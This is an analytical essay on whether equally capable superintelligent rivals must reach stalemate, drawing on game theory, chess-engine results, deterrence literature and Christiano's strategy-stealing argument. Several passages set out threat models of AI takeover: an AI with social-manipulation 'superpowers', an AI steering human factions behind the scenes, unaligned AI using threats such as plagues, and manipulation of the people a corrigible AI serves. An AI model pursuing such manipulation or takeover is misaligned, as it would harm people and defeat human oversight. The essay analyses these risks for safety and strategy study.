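# Superintelligence between equals: stalemate, deterrence and the power of persuasion

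## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence* (2014), still the standard reference, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word more broadly, for any intellect that greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Much of the writing on superintelligence is about what one such system, or its owner, could do to a world of ordinary people. Less has been written about what happens when the opponents are also superhuman.

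Suppose two rival states each run AI systems that plan campaigns, design weapons, analyse intelligence and negotiate far better than any human staff. Whatever one side tries, the other's systems predict it or work out a response within hours. Does it follow that neither can win? The same question arises for three competing firms, or for two AI systems that nobody controls.

Equal ability does not guarantee a stalemate. An actor that always finds the best available reply may still lose, because whether that reply is good enough depends on more than skill.

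The contestants could also include a government that runs on AI advice, a company with a hundred thousand AI workers or a single person with very good tools, each of which could act with far more skill than an unaided human. An *enhanced agent* is any person, firm, state or machine whose strategic ability is well above the ordinary human level. The term includes superintelligences, though most enhanced agents would fall well short of that level.

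Treating a whole state as one agent is a simplification. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). He models the United States and China as unified actors, but notes that private American companies make many of the key decisions about AI. The simplification does little harm in an argument about missiles or chips, but in an argument about persuasion it hides the individual people inside a state who are being persuaded.

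### Equal in skill, in resources or in position

*Parity* means equality between opponents, but the word is of little use unless we say what they are equal in. Two chess players of the same strength have parity in skill. If one of them starts without a queen, they no longer have parity in resources. If they have equal material but start from a position where one king faces a forced mate in four, they have parity in skill and resources but not in position. Between strong players, the side with the extra queen or the mating attack wins, and making both players stronger makes those results more certain.

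Rivalry between enhanced agents divides in the same way, into skill, resources and position. Skill is how well a side reasons, plans and predicts. Resources are the chips, energy, factories, money and weapons it can use to carry out a plan. Position is how far ahead or behind a side is when the contest begins, what forces it already has in place, and whether it must attack or only has to defend.

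Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a nation's power to depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many AI chips it has to run them, since a large number of capable AI agents can do the work of a skilled labour force. Delaney mentions that China might obtain the same models as the United States and still fail to compete, because it has less computing power to run them. The United States would then have many more copies at work. The imbalance with Russia is of a different kind, since Delaney does not think Russia can compete in AI at all, yet it has a nuclear arsenal that American planners cannot ignore.

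Whether an AI has what Bostrom calls a "superpower" depends on who its opponents are. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group on his book, lists six superpowers that an AI might use to take control of the world, including strategising, hacking and social manipulation. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Neither of two equal systems can therefore have a superpower, because each is part of the civilisation that the other must exceed.

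The summary also includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis suggests that the right comparison may be an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have much larger brains than mice but do not rule over them. If Davis is right, skill matters less than some people suppose, even when it is unequal, and resources and position matter more.

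### Four outcomes that pass for stalemate

A *stalemate* is a situation in which no side can improve its position by force or manoeuvre, however skilled it is. Used loosely, the word covers at least four outcomes that have different causes and end in different ways.

In a draw, the contest is over and neither side has gained on the other. Board games can end in draws because their rules provide for a final position. International politics has no last move, so a draw between states is at most a long pause in the contest.

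*Deterrence* means keeping an opponent from acting by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain. In mutual deterrence, each side could do terrible damage to the other, and both refrain. The familiar model is mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power expects the other to survive a first strike with enough weapons to inflict unacceptable harm. The dispute continues, and the peace lasts only as long as both sides believe the threat.

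In a bargained peace, the opponents agree to divide what they want, or agree on limits that both will keep. Both may end up better off than they were, which cannot happen in a draw at chess. The terms may also favor one side, since two equally skilled negotiators can have very unequal bargaining power.

Another possibility is that the two sides fight, both suffer losses, and neither wins. The Iran–Iraq War, for example, lasted eight years and left the border roughly where it had been.

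Delaney distinguishes several of these in his scenarios for the United States and China. In one, threats against AI projects lead to a negotiated slowdown. In another, they set off a war that turns nuclear. He also allows for a limited war, and for a race that continues with neither war nor a winner. Someone who predicts "stalemate" between equals could claim to have been right in nearly all of these cases, so it makes sense to ask for a more exact prediction.

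### One dominant power or several

The opposite of a stalemate is what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others if it chooses. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes his definition, which requires technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The essay adds that people who urge their country to race for AI typically avoid the phrase. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has instead written of "robust military superiority".

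According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, such an advantage takes more than the power to destroy. Domination may require that no existing or future attack can unseat the dominant actor. So if two states can each wreck the other, neither has a decisive advantage. The entry adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the circumstances. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve very little today.

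Other authors divide the scale more finely. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries in most matters while their nuclear deterrent stays intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would remove the deterrent as well. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a state almost sure to get its way, from what he calls an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with negligible losses. The difference matters to a state that could defeat a rival but might lose a few cities in doing so.

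The words "if it chooses" are contentious. Bostrom treats having the advantage and using it as separate questions, but the blogger pimpale combines them in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. For pimpale, an actor has the advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while continuing its own development. A bioweapon that spares a chosen few, one of pimpale's examples, might serve a terrorist group but would be useless to a democracy, because a democracy would never release it.

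The closest historical parallel pimpale finds is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several senior officers argued for a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower recoiled at how many people it would kill. America may have had the advantage by Bostrom's test and declined to use it, but it is doubtful that it ever had the advantage by pimpale's. Bostrom's usage is better suited to a contest between equals, because a rival has to prepare for what its opponent could do long before it learns what the opponent wants.

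An actor that used such an advantage could create a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control such things as taxation and the allocation of territory. Examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, and even a moral code that enforces itself once enough people have adopted it.

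In a multipolar world, by contrast, no single agent takes over. *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group, notes that what a power wants and can do is enough to forecast a world it dominates, but forecasting a multipolar world also requires knowing how the powers will treat each other.

The two worlds are not sharply distinct. pimpale points out that if an enforceable treaty set up a joint international AI project and punished any country that defected, the project's collective leadership would gain a decisive advantage. Equal powers that bargained well enough could therefore become a single power without any of them being defeated.

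### Why persuasion enters

Chips, missiles and money matter only when someone decides how to use them, and for now people make most of those decisions. Persuading those people can shift a balance of power that force cannot. When a general refuses an order, a parliament cuts a budget or voters no longer see the point of the rivalry, their side loses resources just as it would in a bombing raid, but there may be nothing to retaliate against.

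In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an extreme case, in which a power is so far ahead that it persuades other nations to disarm by propaganda alone, without threats. pimpale lists social engineering among routes to dominance that might each be enough alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, describes a messier scenario in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He suggests that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI serving as strategic adviser to one of them or manipulating events behind the scenes, and somehow ending up in charge.

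People disagree about whether the public would let this happen. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts its author's conversation with a sceptic, who argued that there is something close to an efficient market for power, because people notice strange happenings, adapt to new tricks and push back, whereas a computer can be fine one minute and hacked the next. The author replied that some historical figures did talk their way to enormous power, and that an AI could pick several human proxies and help them do the same. Both men argued from general impressions, and we can't learn much from either point about a target population with equally skilled persuaders on its own side.

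Persuasion can work by argument, deception or manipulation. Argument offers reasons that the listener can examine and reject. Deception creates a false belief. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement through pressure, fear, flattery or well-chosen timing, and need not involve a false statement. These forms mix in practice, and their effect also depends on who is speaking. A commenter on *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* remarks that a sentence may work when a large and frightening man says it but fail when it comes from a child, or from something the listener takes to be an AI.

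### Who expects what

Some authors expect a balance of power. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the great powers already hold each other in check, because each can sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. The economist Robin Hanson, whom *Superintelligence 17* calls perhaps the loudest advocate of this side, expects many powers to persist for reasons mostly unrelated to threats. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the discussion under Katja Grace's post that very fast and surprising progress could give one project a decisive advantage, but that otherwise he saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

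Others expect whoever passes a threshold first to win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He writes that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and keep the military balance, but that it can't do so in superintelligence. Delaney, by contrast, argues that reaching superintelligence a week early would not by itself bring supremacy. In his view, the outcome depends on the size of the gap, and a rival that always stays nearly as good is unlikely to lose its independence.

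Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points out that political units have grown from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. This trend has not yet produced a single top-level authority, though, and Bostrom calls the question open.

A third expectation is that equals, or near-equals, will fight. The balance that Hendrycks and colleagues describe rests on a fear that could also destroy it, because a state that sees a rival about to gain a permanent lead may prefer to strike while it still can. They recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a staunch pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither target was yet a nuclear equal of the United States, and the case for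 attacking each was that it might become one.

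## What equal skill implies in a contest

Whether equally skilled players must draw is partly a mathematical question, and mathematicians had answered much of it before 1930. If neither player makes mistakes, the result depends on the rules and the starting position. In some games perfect players always draw, and in others one of them always wins.

### Two theorems about perfect play

In 1913, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved a theorem about games like chess, in which two players take turns, both see the whole board, chance plays no part and the game must end. In every such game, either the first player can force a win, or the second player can, or both can force at least a draw.

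This is easiest to see by working backwards. Every final position is a win, a loss or a draw. One move earlier, the player to move has a winning position if any available move leads to a win, a lost position if every move leads to defeat, and a drawn position otherwise. Repeating this step eventually classifies the opening position too.

Two perfect players would get the same result every time they played a given game from the same starting position. Noughts and crosses and draughts would always end in a draw. In Connect Four, the player who moves first would always win, even though the two are equally skilled. In Nim, where players take turns removing counters from heaps, the winner depends on the heaps. The first player wins from heaps of three, four and five, but loses from heaps of one, three, five and seven.

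Unlike Zermelo's theorem, the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928, can handle games in which the players move at the same time or conceal something. It applies when two players, each with a finite list of strategies, play a *zero-sum game*, a contest in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The players may choose among their strategies at random, with any odds they like. Von Neumann proved that every such game has a *value*, the average result when both sides play as well as possible. One player can guarantee an average at least that good, and the opponent can guarantee that it will be no better.

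A game is symmetric if both players have the same options and the same payoffs, so that swapping seats changes nothing. The value of a symmetric zero-sum game is zero. Suppose it were one point in favour of the player on the left. That player would have a strategy that gains at least a point per game on average, whatever the opponent does. But the player on the right could use the same strategy. Both would then gain at least a point on average, which is impossible when each player's gain is the other's loss. The same reasoning rules out a value in favour of the player on the right.

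### An even average is not a draw

If a game has a value of zero, neither player can expect to come out ahead. Individual matches may still have winners, and in many games most matches do.

In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose each option with equal probability. If both players do this, all nine pairs of choices are equally likely, and three of them are ties, so two plays in three have a winner. Over 100 plays, the two players will win roughly the same number of times, but the chance that they win exactly the same number is about one in twenty.

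A person who plays rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die will break even, on average, against a superintelligence that can't predict or tamper with the die. This kind of parity takes no skill. But if they played only once, for everything they owned, each would have a one-in-three chance of losing it all.

The board game Hex cannot end in a draw. Piet Hein, a Danish mathematician and poet, introduced it in 1942, and the mathematician John Nash rediscovered it at Princeton a few years later. Two players, Red and Blue, take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, usually 11 by 11, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges. Once the board is full, exactly one player has succeeded. If Red's stones do not connect Red's edges, the blue stones blocking them form an unbroken chain between Blue's edges.

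Around 1949 Nash proved that the first player can always win at Hex. Since the game has no draws, one of the players must have a winning strategy, by Zermelo's theorem. Suppose it is the second player. The first player can then put a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow the second player's strategy as if the opponent had moved first. If the strategy calls for the cell where the extra stone lies, the first player puts another stone anywhere. An extra stone never hurts its owner, so the first player would win as well. The two players cannot both win, so the second player has no winning strategy and the first player must have one. Game theorists call this a strategy-stealing argument, a name that Paul Christiano later borrowed for a claim about rival AI systems.

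Nash's proof that the first player has a winning strategy in Hex doesn't show what the winning moves are. By 2013 researchers had solved every opening on boards up to 9 by 9, but the usual board has more than 10<sup>56</sup> possible positions. A very strong player who moves first can still make a mistake on that board and lose.

If two perfect Hex players toss a coin for the first move, the game becomes symmetric and its value is zero. The toss determines who wins, so each player wins half the time, and there are never any draws.

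### Chess between equal machines

Most experts believe chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. The best evidence comes from machines that play against themselves, because the two sides are then almost equally skilled.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) reports a large experiment of this kind. AlphaZero is a DeepMind system that learns a game from only its rules and practice against itself. The researchers, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, wanted to know whether small changes to the rules would make chess less prone to draws. They trained a separate version of AlphaZero on ordinary chess and on each of nine variants. Each version then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 games at one minute per move. The researchers added some randomness to the first 20 half-moves so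 that AlphaZero would not keep playing much the same game.

In ordinary chess, about 88% of games were draws at one second per move, and about 98% at one minute. The share of draws also rose with thinking time in all nine variants. The table gives White's average score in some of these variants, counting a draw as half a win. A score of 50% would mean moving first brought no advantage.

| Rules | White's score, 1 second per move | White's score, 1 minute per move |
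|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| Torpedo (pawns may advance two squares at any time) | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Pawn-back (pawns may retreat) | 51.1% | 50.1% |

Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No-castling and Stalemate-as-a-win had the most decisive games and gave White the largest advantage. In the two Torpedo variants, pawns move faster, which helps the attacker. Pawn-back chess, which lets the defender repair weak squares, was among the variants with the most draws. The rules therefore had a clear effect on how often equal players drew, although more thinking time led to more draws in every variant.

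Counting stalemate as a win had little effect on how often games were drawn. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later account of the same work, reports that draws fell by 2.4% at one second per move and by 0.8% at one minute per move. Kramnik concluded that a good defender can nearly always secure a draw some other way.

Better play brings the result of a game closer to the result of perfect play, which by Zermelo's theorem is fixed for each position and may be a draw or a win. One AlphaZero result suggests that stronger play doesn't always lead to draws. In Pawn-sideways chess, where pawns may also step sideways, White scored only 50.5% overall at one minute per move, but 100% in a small sample of games played at the same speed from an opening called the Chigorin Defence. Tomašev and colleagues call this finding preliminary. If it holds up, Black's position is lost after a handful of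 moves, however well Black plays from there.

The 98% figure may also be a little too high for equals in general. Both sides were copies of one network, so they were likely to overlook the same mistakes. Two different systems of equal strength would probably exploit each other's mistakes more often.

The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading contest between chess programs, have had to design it around the engines' tendency to draw. They start games from openings that already favour one side instead of from the normal position, and each pair of engines plays every opening twice, with colours reversed. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists 81 draws in the 100-game final of 2018–19, 50 in the final of autumn 2023 and 36 in that of early 2026. Engines became much stronger over those years, so weaker play cannot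 explain the fall in draws.

More lopsided openings probably caused the rise in wins. In the forum thread *TCEC S29 division P started* (2026), Norm Pollock counted 91 wins in the 224 games of the qualifying division for the 2026 final, all by White and two due to crashes. Pollock took the increase as a sign that the openings had become more biased.

Unequal openings can also reveal differences in skill that a balanced start would hide. In *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler recalls that Stockfish had defended bad positions much better than its rival Leela in the previous final. Stockfish won the 2026 final by 59 points to 41, so that match was not quite between equals either.

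When two chess engines are close in strength, the results cancel out over a pair of games in which they swap sides. *Season 27 superfinal games 71-80* (2024), an entry in a blog that follows the championship, records five consecutive pairs that ended level. In four of them White won both games, so each engine won from the better side and lost from the worse one. Counting only pairs would make this look like a stalemate, although eight of the ten games had a winner. Rival states cannot swap positions and repeat the contest.

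### How much a small lead matters

Exact parity is rare outside games. A more useful question is how often a slightly stronger side wins, and economists often answer it with a contest function:

p = A<sup>m</sup> / (A<sup>m</sup> + B<sup>m</sup>)

p is the chance that side A wins, A and B are the strengths of the two sides, and m measures how decisive small differences are. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses this function, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, as a simple description of combat. Only the ratio of strengths matters, so the odds stay the same if both sides become ten times stronger. The formula therefore does not make a draw more likely between superhuman opponents than between ordinary people.

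| A's lead over B | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

With a 10% lead, A is barely a favourite at m = 1 and almost certain to win at m = 50. So when two sides are nearly equal in strength, the weaker one may have a nearly even chance of winning or almost none, depending on the contest.

At low m, luck and circumstance outweigh a modest advantage. This is probably true of a close election, where a scandal or a recession can undo a better campaign, and of a battle decided by weather or a misread order. At high m, a slight advantage is almost always enough to win. In automated trading, the order that arrives a fraction of a millisecond earlier gets the price. A sealed-bid auction is the extreme case, with an infinite m, because a bid that is one dollar higher wins outright.

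A long series of small contests can behave like one contest with a high m. At m = 1, a side with a 10% lead wins 52.4% of encounters. If the encounters are independent, it has about a 93% chance of winning the majority of 1,001 of them. This could matter for rivals whose AI systems meet in thousands of minor engagements, such as attempts to break into each other's networks. But the encounters become less independent if the loser learns from each defeat.

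Skill might also change m. If better planning removes many of the accidents that used to decide battles, a 10% lead in chips or missiles will count for more. I know of no measurement of m for contests between advanced AI systems, so any particular value is a guess.

The basic formula always produces a winner. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) discusses a version that allows draws, which amounts to raising p to a further power k. This k can be read as the number of separate rounds a side must win in a row to prevail, with anything less counting as a draw. When k is 1, two equals never draw. When k is 2, each wins a quarter of the time and they draw the other half. When k is 3, they draw three times in four. Equals always have the same chance of winning as each other, but the size of that chance depends on the structure of the contest. An invasion that needs a successful landing, then a breakout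 and then a march on the capital has a high k, so equals will often fight it to a standstill.

Two equal rivals can also spend as much on a contest as the prize is worth. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the average gain when contestants choose how much to spend on winning. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth $100. At m = 1, each spends $25 for an even chance of the prize, and so comes out $25 ahead on average. At m = 2, each spends $50 and the average gain is zero. It remains zero at every higher m. A higher m makes small differences more decisive, so each side has to spend more to stay level, until together they spend the full $100.

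### Hidden plans

Two sides with equal total strength will rarely be equal at every point where they meet. The standard model is the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel described in 1921. Two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. Paarporn and Marden (2026) apply the game to areas including cyber defence, election campaigns and advertising in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*.

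Suppose each colonel has 60 soldiers and there are three battlefields of equal worth. If one colonel sends 20 soldiers to each, an opponent who foresees this can send 30 to the first, 30 to the second and none to the third, and win two. Any fixed plan has the same weakness, because the opponent can concede the battlefield where the plan puts the most soldiers and have enough to win the other two.

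A good player must therefore randomise. Paarporn and Marden point out that an adversary who can anticipate a fixed allocation can exploit it. A predictable plan, however clever, would be especially dangerous between enhanced agents, because each may be able to reconstruct the other's reasoning.

*Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) gives the solution for equal budgets. Each side should randomize the fraction of its force that it sends to each battlefield, with every value from zero to twice that battlefield's share of the total value equally likely. In the example, each field gets between 0 and 40 soldiers, and the three numbers must add up to 60. The average is 20 per field, as in the even split, but the opponent can't predict which fields will have few soldiers.

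With these strategies, each colonel wins one and a half battlefields on average. Neither can win all three in a single encounter, since that would take more soldiers than the opponent has. Leaving aside exact ties, every encounter ends two to one, so every encounter has a winner even though the colonels are equal in skill and resources.

The solution changes if one battlefield is worth half the total or more. Both sides then send everything there, and neither gains on the other. A rivalry over one overwhelming prize may therefore end in deadlock where a rivalry over several smaller ones would not. Secrecy also matters, because a side that had to deploy in full view would lose. Each side therefore has a strong reason to conceal its own plans and uncover its opponent's.

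Even this simple game was hard to solve. Paarporn and Marden credit Borel's 1921 paper with the solution for three equal battlefields and equal budgets, while *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (2019) attributes it to Borel's work with Jean Ville in 1938. No one solved the game for equal battlefields and unequal budgets until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson found a method for three or more battlefields.

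### What the games leave out

These results all describe contests much simpler than a rivalry between states or AI systems. War is not zero-sum, because fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there may be a settlement that both prefer to any battle. Von Neumann's theorem is also limited to two players. With three, two can combine against the third, and equal skill does not protect a player from being the one left out.

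The rules of real contests are not fixed either. The person with the die was safe only because the rules of rock-paper-scissors gave the opponent no way to interfere with the die. A chess engine is likewise limited to legal moves, but a state can look for new allies, break a treaty or switch from military to financial pressure.

The players also don't know every move. Von Neumann's guarantee covers only the strategies on the list, and a general staff cannot list a weapon that nobody has invented. AlphaZero became so strong at each chess variant because the researchers could give it complete, exact rules to practise with, which nobody can write for war or diplomacy. Two superintelligent rivals might search for new moves equally well and still find different ones, and an early discovery by one could decide the contest before the other had a reply.

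## Whether each side can copy the other's strategy

In a symmetric zero-sum game, neither player can expect to gain, because each could use any strategy that worked for the other. That proof does not cover real rivals, which differ in size and want different things. *Strategy-stealing* is the argument that much the same result still holds, because an actor with equal means can copy whatever strategy would win for its opponent. As in Nash's proof for Hex, the strategy only has to be available to both sides.

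*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies the idea to a contest between humans and unaligned AI, meaning AI systems with goals people did not intend. Most of the reasoning also applies to rival states or firms.

### Ninety-nine groups of humans

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%. The humans have capable AI systems that do what they ask, and could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the unaligned AI does, there are 100 equal competitors, and each can expect to end up with 1% of the total. The humans can therefore expect to keep their 99%.

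Copying works only if, for any strategy the AI might use, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible" influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for. Money and computing power are flexible, while a warehouse full of paperclips is not. Humans need flexibility because they have not yet worked out what they want in the long run, unlike an AI that wants only to make paperclips, the stock example of an unaligned goal.

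Christiano expects this difference to matter less than it seems. The paperclip maker, like nearly anyone with large ambitions, must first earn money, build factories and protect itself. An aligned AI can make the same investments and keep the profits for its own side.

He does not prove the assumption. He considers it not strictly true but close enough to use as a starting point, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. Some readers went through the list and concluded that the assumption is mostly false.

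### What the symmetry argument proves

The argument about 99 groups comes from *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. In a unit-sum game, the players divide a fixed total, so their shares always add up to one. Taylor also assumes that the game is symmetric and that the majority knows its opponents' policy, meaning the probabilities with which they choose their actions. A coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can then expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total.

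In the example, k is 100. The majority splits into 99 groups of the same size as the minority, and each group picks its actions independently, using the minority's probabilities. The 100 groups are then interchangeable, so each has the same expected share. Under the theorem, when k is 2, a side with half the players can expect half the pie.

A majority does not always get a share proportional to its size. In one simple game, five people have a dollar each and choose either red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group divides the money. Two of the five are allies, so one chooses red and the other blue. The other three lose all $3 if they choose the same colour. Their best reply is to split two and one, which loses them 50 cents in total. Two of the three can copy the allies, but the third has nobody to pair with. The three make up 60% of the players but finish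 with $2.50 of the $5, the half that Taylor's theorem guarantees them.

Taylor cautions that the theorem applies to a model in which an action means the same thing whoever takes it. In the world, the right action depends on the actor's situation. If a rival buys the best river valley for hydroelectric power, for example, nobody else can buy it. Others have to work out what the equivalent purchase would be for them, and Taylor leaves open how to do this in general.

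### Aims that cannot be copied

Christiano considers the alignment problem the most important reason that copying a strategy can fail. If engineers can build a very capable AI but cannot choose its goals, building one is a good strategy only for someone whose goals happen to match the AI's. Two rival states in this position would be evenly matched, but both might lose to their own AIs.

Institutions can cause similar trouble. Large organisations may work best when they pursue something easy to measure, such as quarterly profit or clicks. People who care about such things would then find it easier to build effective organisations than people whose goals are harder to measure. Christiano is less worried about this, because he thinks institutions are still much weaker than the humans in them.

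Values also drift between generations. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the twenty-first century had no good way to act on them, though one who wanted his descendants to decide for themselves did not have this problem. Christiano considers this drift the most important way strategy-stealing has failed historically. It worries him less for the future, partly because he is willing to let later generations hold different values from his, as earlier generations did for him.

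An AI may also gain by betting on assumptions that the evidence has not settled. Humans could have their AI adopt a competitor's assumptions for a while, so that both sides win or lose the same bets. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, pointed out that the competitor could exploit this. It could choose a claim that implies it would win a future war, pretend to find the claim likely, and wait for the other side to copy the belief. The other side would then expect to lose, and the competitor could demand a generous settlement.

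Finally, people want things other than influence over the distant future. If the unaligned AI has 1% of the resources and invests everything, while humans invest a tenth of theirs and spend the rest on living well, the AI makes about 9% of the total investment. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage that leaves the basic argument intact, but Dai replies that humanity could still lose much of what the universe has to offer.

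### Threats, risks and divided majorities

The 99 groups of humans were safe partly because the total resources could not shrink. If resources can be destroyed, a small group may gain a great deal by threatening to destroy them. A group with 1% of the world's resources could demand half of them and threaten to destroy everything if refused. The majority cannot make the same threat effectively, because it would be risking its own 99% to frighten a group that has only 1% to lose.

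Recklessness gives a similar advantage. An actor that hardly cares whether the world survives can use dangerous technologies that a cautious rival must avoid. A critic of the assumption illustrated this with a game between players A and B. Each values its own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0. A values a victory for B at 2, since the world would survive, but B values a victory for A at 0.

A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button. Whoever presses it has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both sides. If A passes, B gets the same choice. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no risk of ruin.

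B would press the button, because a 60% chance of victory is worth 1.8 to B and an even chance only 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 1.2 to A (60% of 2), while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering 2. A therefore surrenders at once. The players have the same moves and reason equally well, and A even has the first turn, but B wins every time because A cares more about avoiding ruin.

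Christiano does not think recklessness is a large problem in practice, since it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. When Dai pointed out that some people might want to cause extinction, Christiano agreed that they would have an advantage too.

Coordination is the remaining problem in this group. Actors with a simple goal may find it easier to agree on a plan than actors with complicated ones. Two AI systems that both want paperclips could pool all their resources, while 99 human groups might spend much of their time fighting each other. Taylor's theorem does not require the groups to share secrets or plans, but it does require each of them to follow the strategy, and groups that use up their resources against one another are not following it.

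### Changing what the other side wants

Any strategy that serves people is vulnerable to threats against them. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and an AI that serves humans could not make an equivalent threat in return. The paperclip AI may be vulnerable too, because machines depend on power stations, chip factories and other complicated infrastructure that an opponent could attack.

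Christiano calls a nonviolent version of this weakness *persuasion as fragility*. Suppose an AI's goal is to do whatever a man called Paul wants. If an opponent can change what Paul wants, the AI will work just as skilfully for the new goal, so the opponent does not have to kill Paul or outwit the AI. An AI with a fixed goal of its own doesn't take its goal from anyone's wishes, so its opponents cannot use the same attack against it.

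Paul could protect himself by refusing to talk to anyone except under tightly controlled conditions. Christiano thinks people would find this much harder to accept than physical protection, because most would be fairly content to live behind walls that kept out anything frightening but would lose far more by cutting themselves off from other people.

Paul's AI could instead read everything before Paul does and remove whatever looked manipulative. That would make the AI the main influence on Paul's opinions, and a flaw in its filter could mislead him as badly as the opponent would have. Or the AI could do what Paul would want if nobody had manipulated him, an idea Christiano mentions in the discussion of his essay. It would then have to decide which of Paul's changes of mind were genuine, and would sometimes overrule him when he had learned something.

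If two states' AI systems both answer to humans, both states share this weakness, so it need not favour either. Much would depend on who gives the orders. A dictator who sees few people and reads only official papers is hard to reach, but anyone who does reach him may redirect the whole state at once. An opponent can reach a democracy's voters more easily, but has to change a great many minds to get the same result.

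*Asymmetric persuasion* can occur even if no AI takes orders from anyone, because people accept some ideas more readily than others. Christiano imagines a world in which it is easier to convince people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to adopt subtler and more complicated values. Those who favour complexity could then gain followers by persuasion, and their rivals could not copy this strategy, even with equally good persuaders.

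The rivals could try to simplify their own message. A party that wants a careful compromise over pensions might win more votes with a slogan about protecting the old. But the people it persuaded would support the slogan, and might turn against the party when they saw the compromise.

An early advantage in persuasion can also affect which strategies each side can copy later. Many strategies work by helping people who share one's values, for example by hiring them or lending them money. Christiano points out that a majority can copy such a strategy from a minority, but not the reverse. If a movement persuades enough people to become the majority, its opponents can no longer use strategies they could have used before.

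Christiano thinks asymmetric persuasion is ultimately more important than persuasion as fragility, because it can matter before anyone has built very powerful AI. He credits Dai with drawing attention to it. He does not regard every change of view caused by persuasion as a loss, since he endorses some of the arguments and deliberation that formed his own views. He would feel differently about an argument that someone had found by trying huge numbers of messages until one converted the listener.

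Both failures can occur even if the two sides have equally skilled persuaders. An AI with a fixed goal would be immune to an attack that works on Paul, and a catchy ideology would beat a subtle one. Christiano doesn't estimate the size of these effects, which is an empirical question.

### Human error and human control

Dai's broadest objection is that the humans an aligned AI serves make many mistakes in pursuing what they want. An AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that plans for a goal with superhuman skill, and worse still if a hostile AI exploits each one.

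The difficulty is greatest for a *corrigible* AI, one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Christiano hoped to build such systems by having them serve their users' short-term preferences, but Dai doubted that this approach could compete with a machine that plans for the long term. If a hostile AI has a strategy too complex for the user to understand, how can the user's AI adopt it?

Christiano answered that he had meant the aligned AI would find its strategy with whatever procedure the other AI had used, not by watching the other AI and copying its moves. He also interpreted short-term preferences broadly. Without specifying "start a car company", a user could tell the AI to make money and then ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits. If the user believed that rivals were gathering more useful resources, an AI that served the user well would gather those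 resources too.

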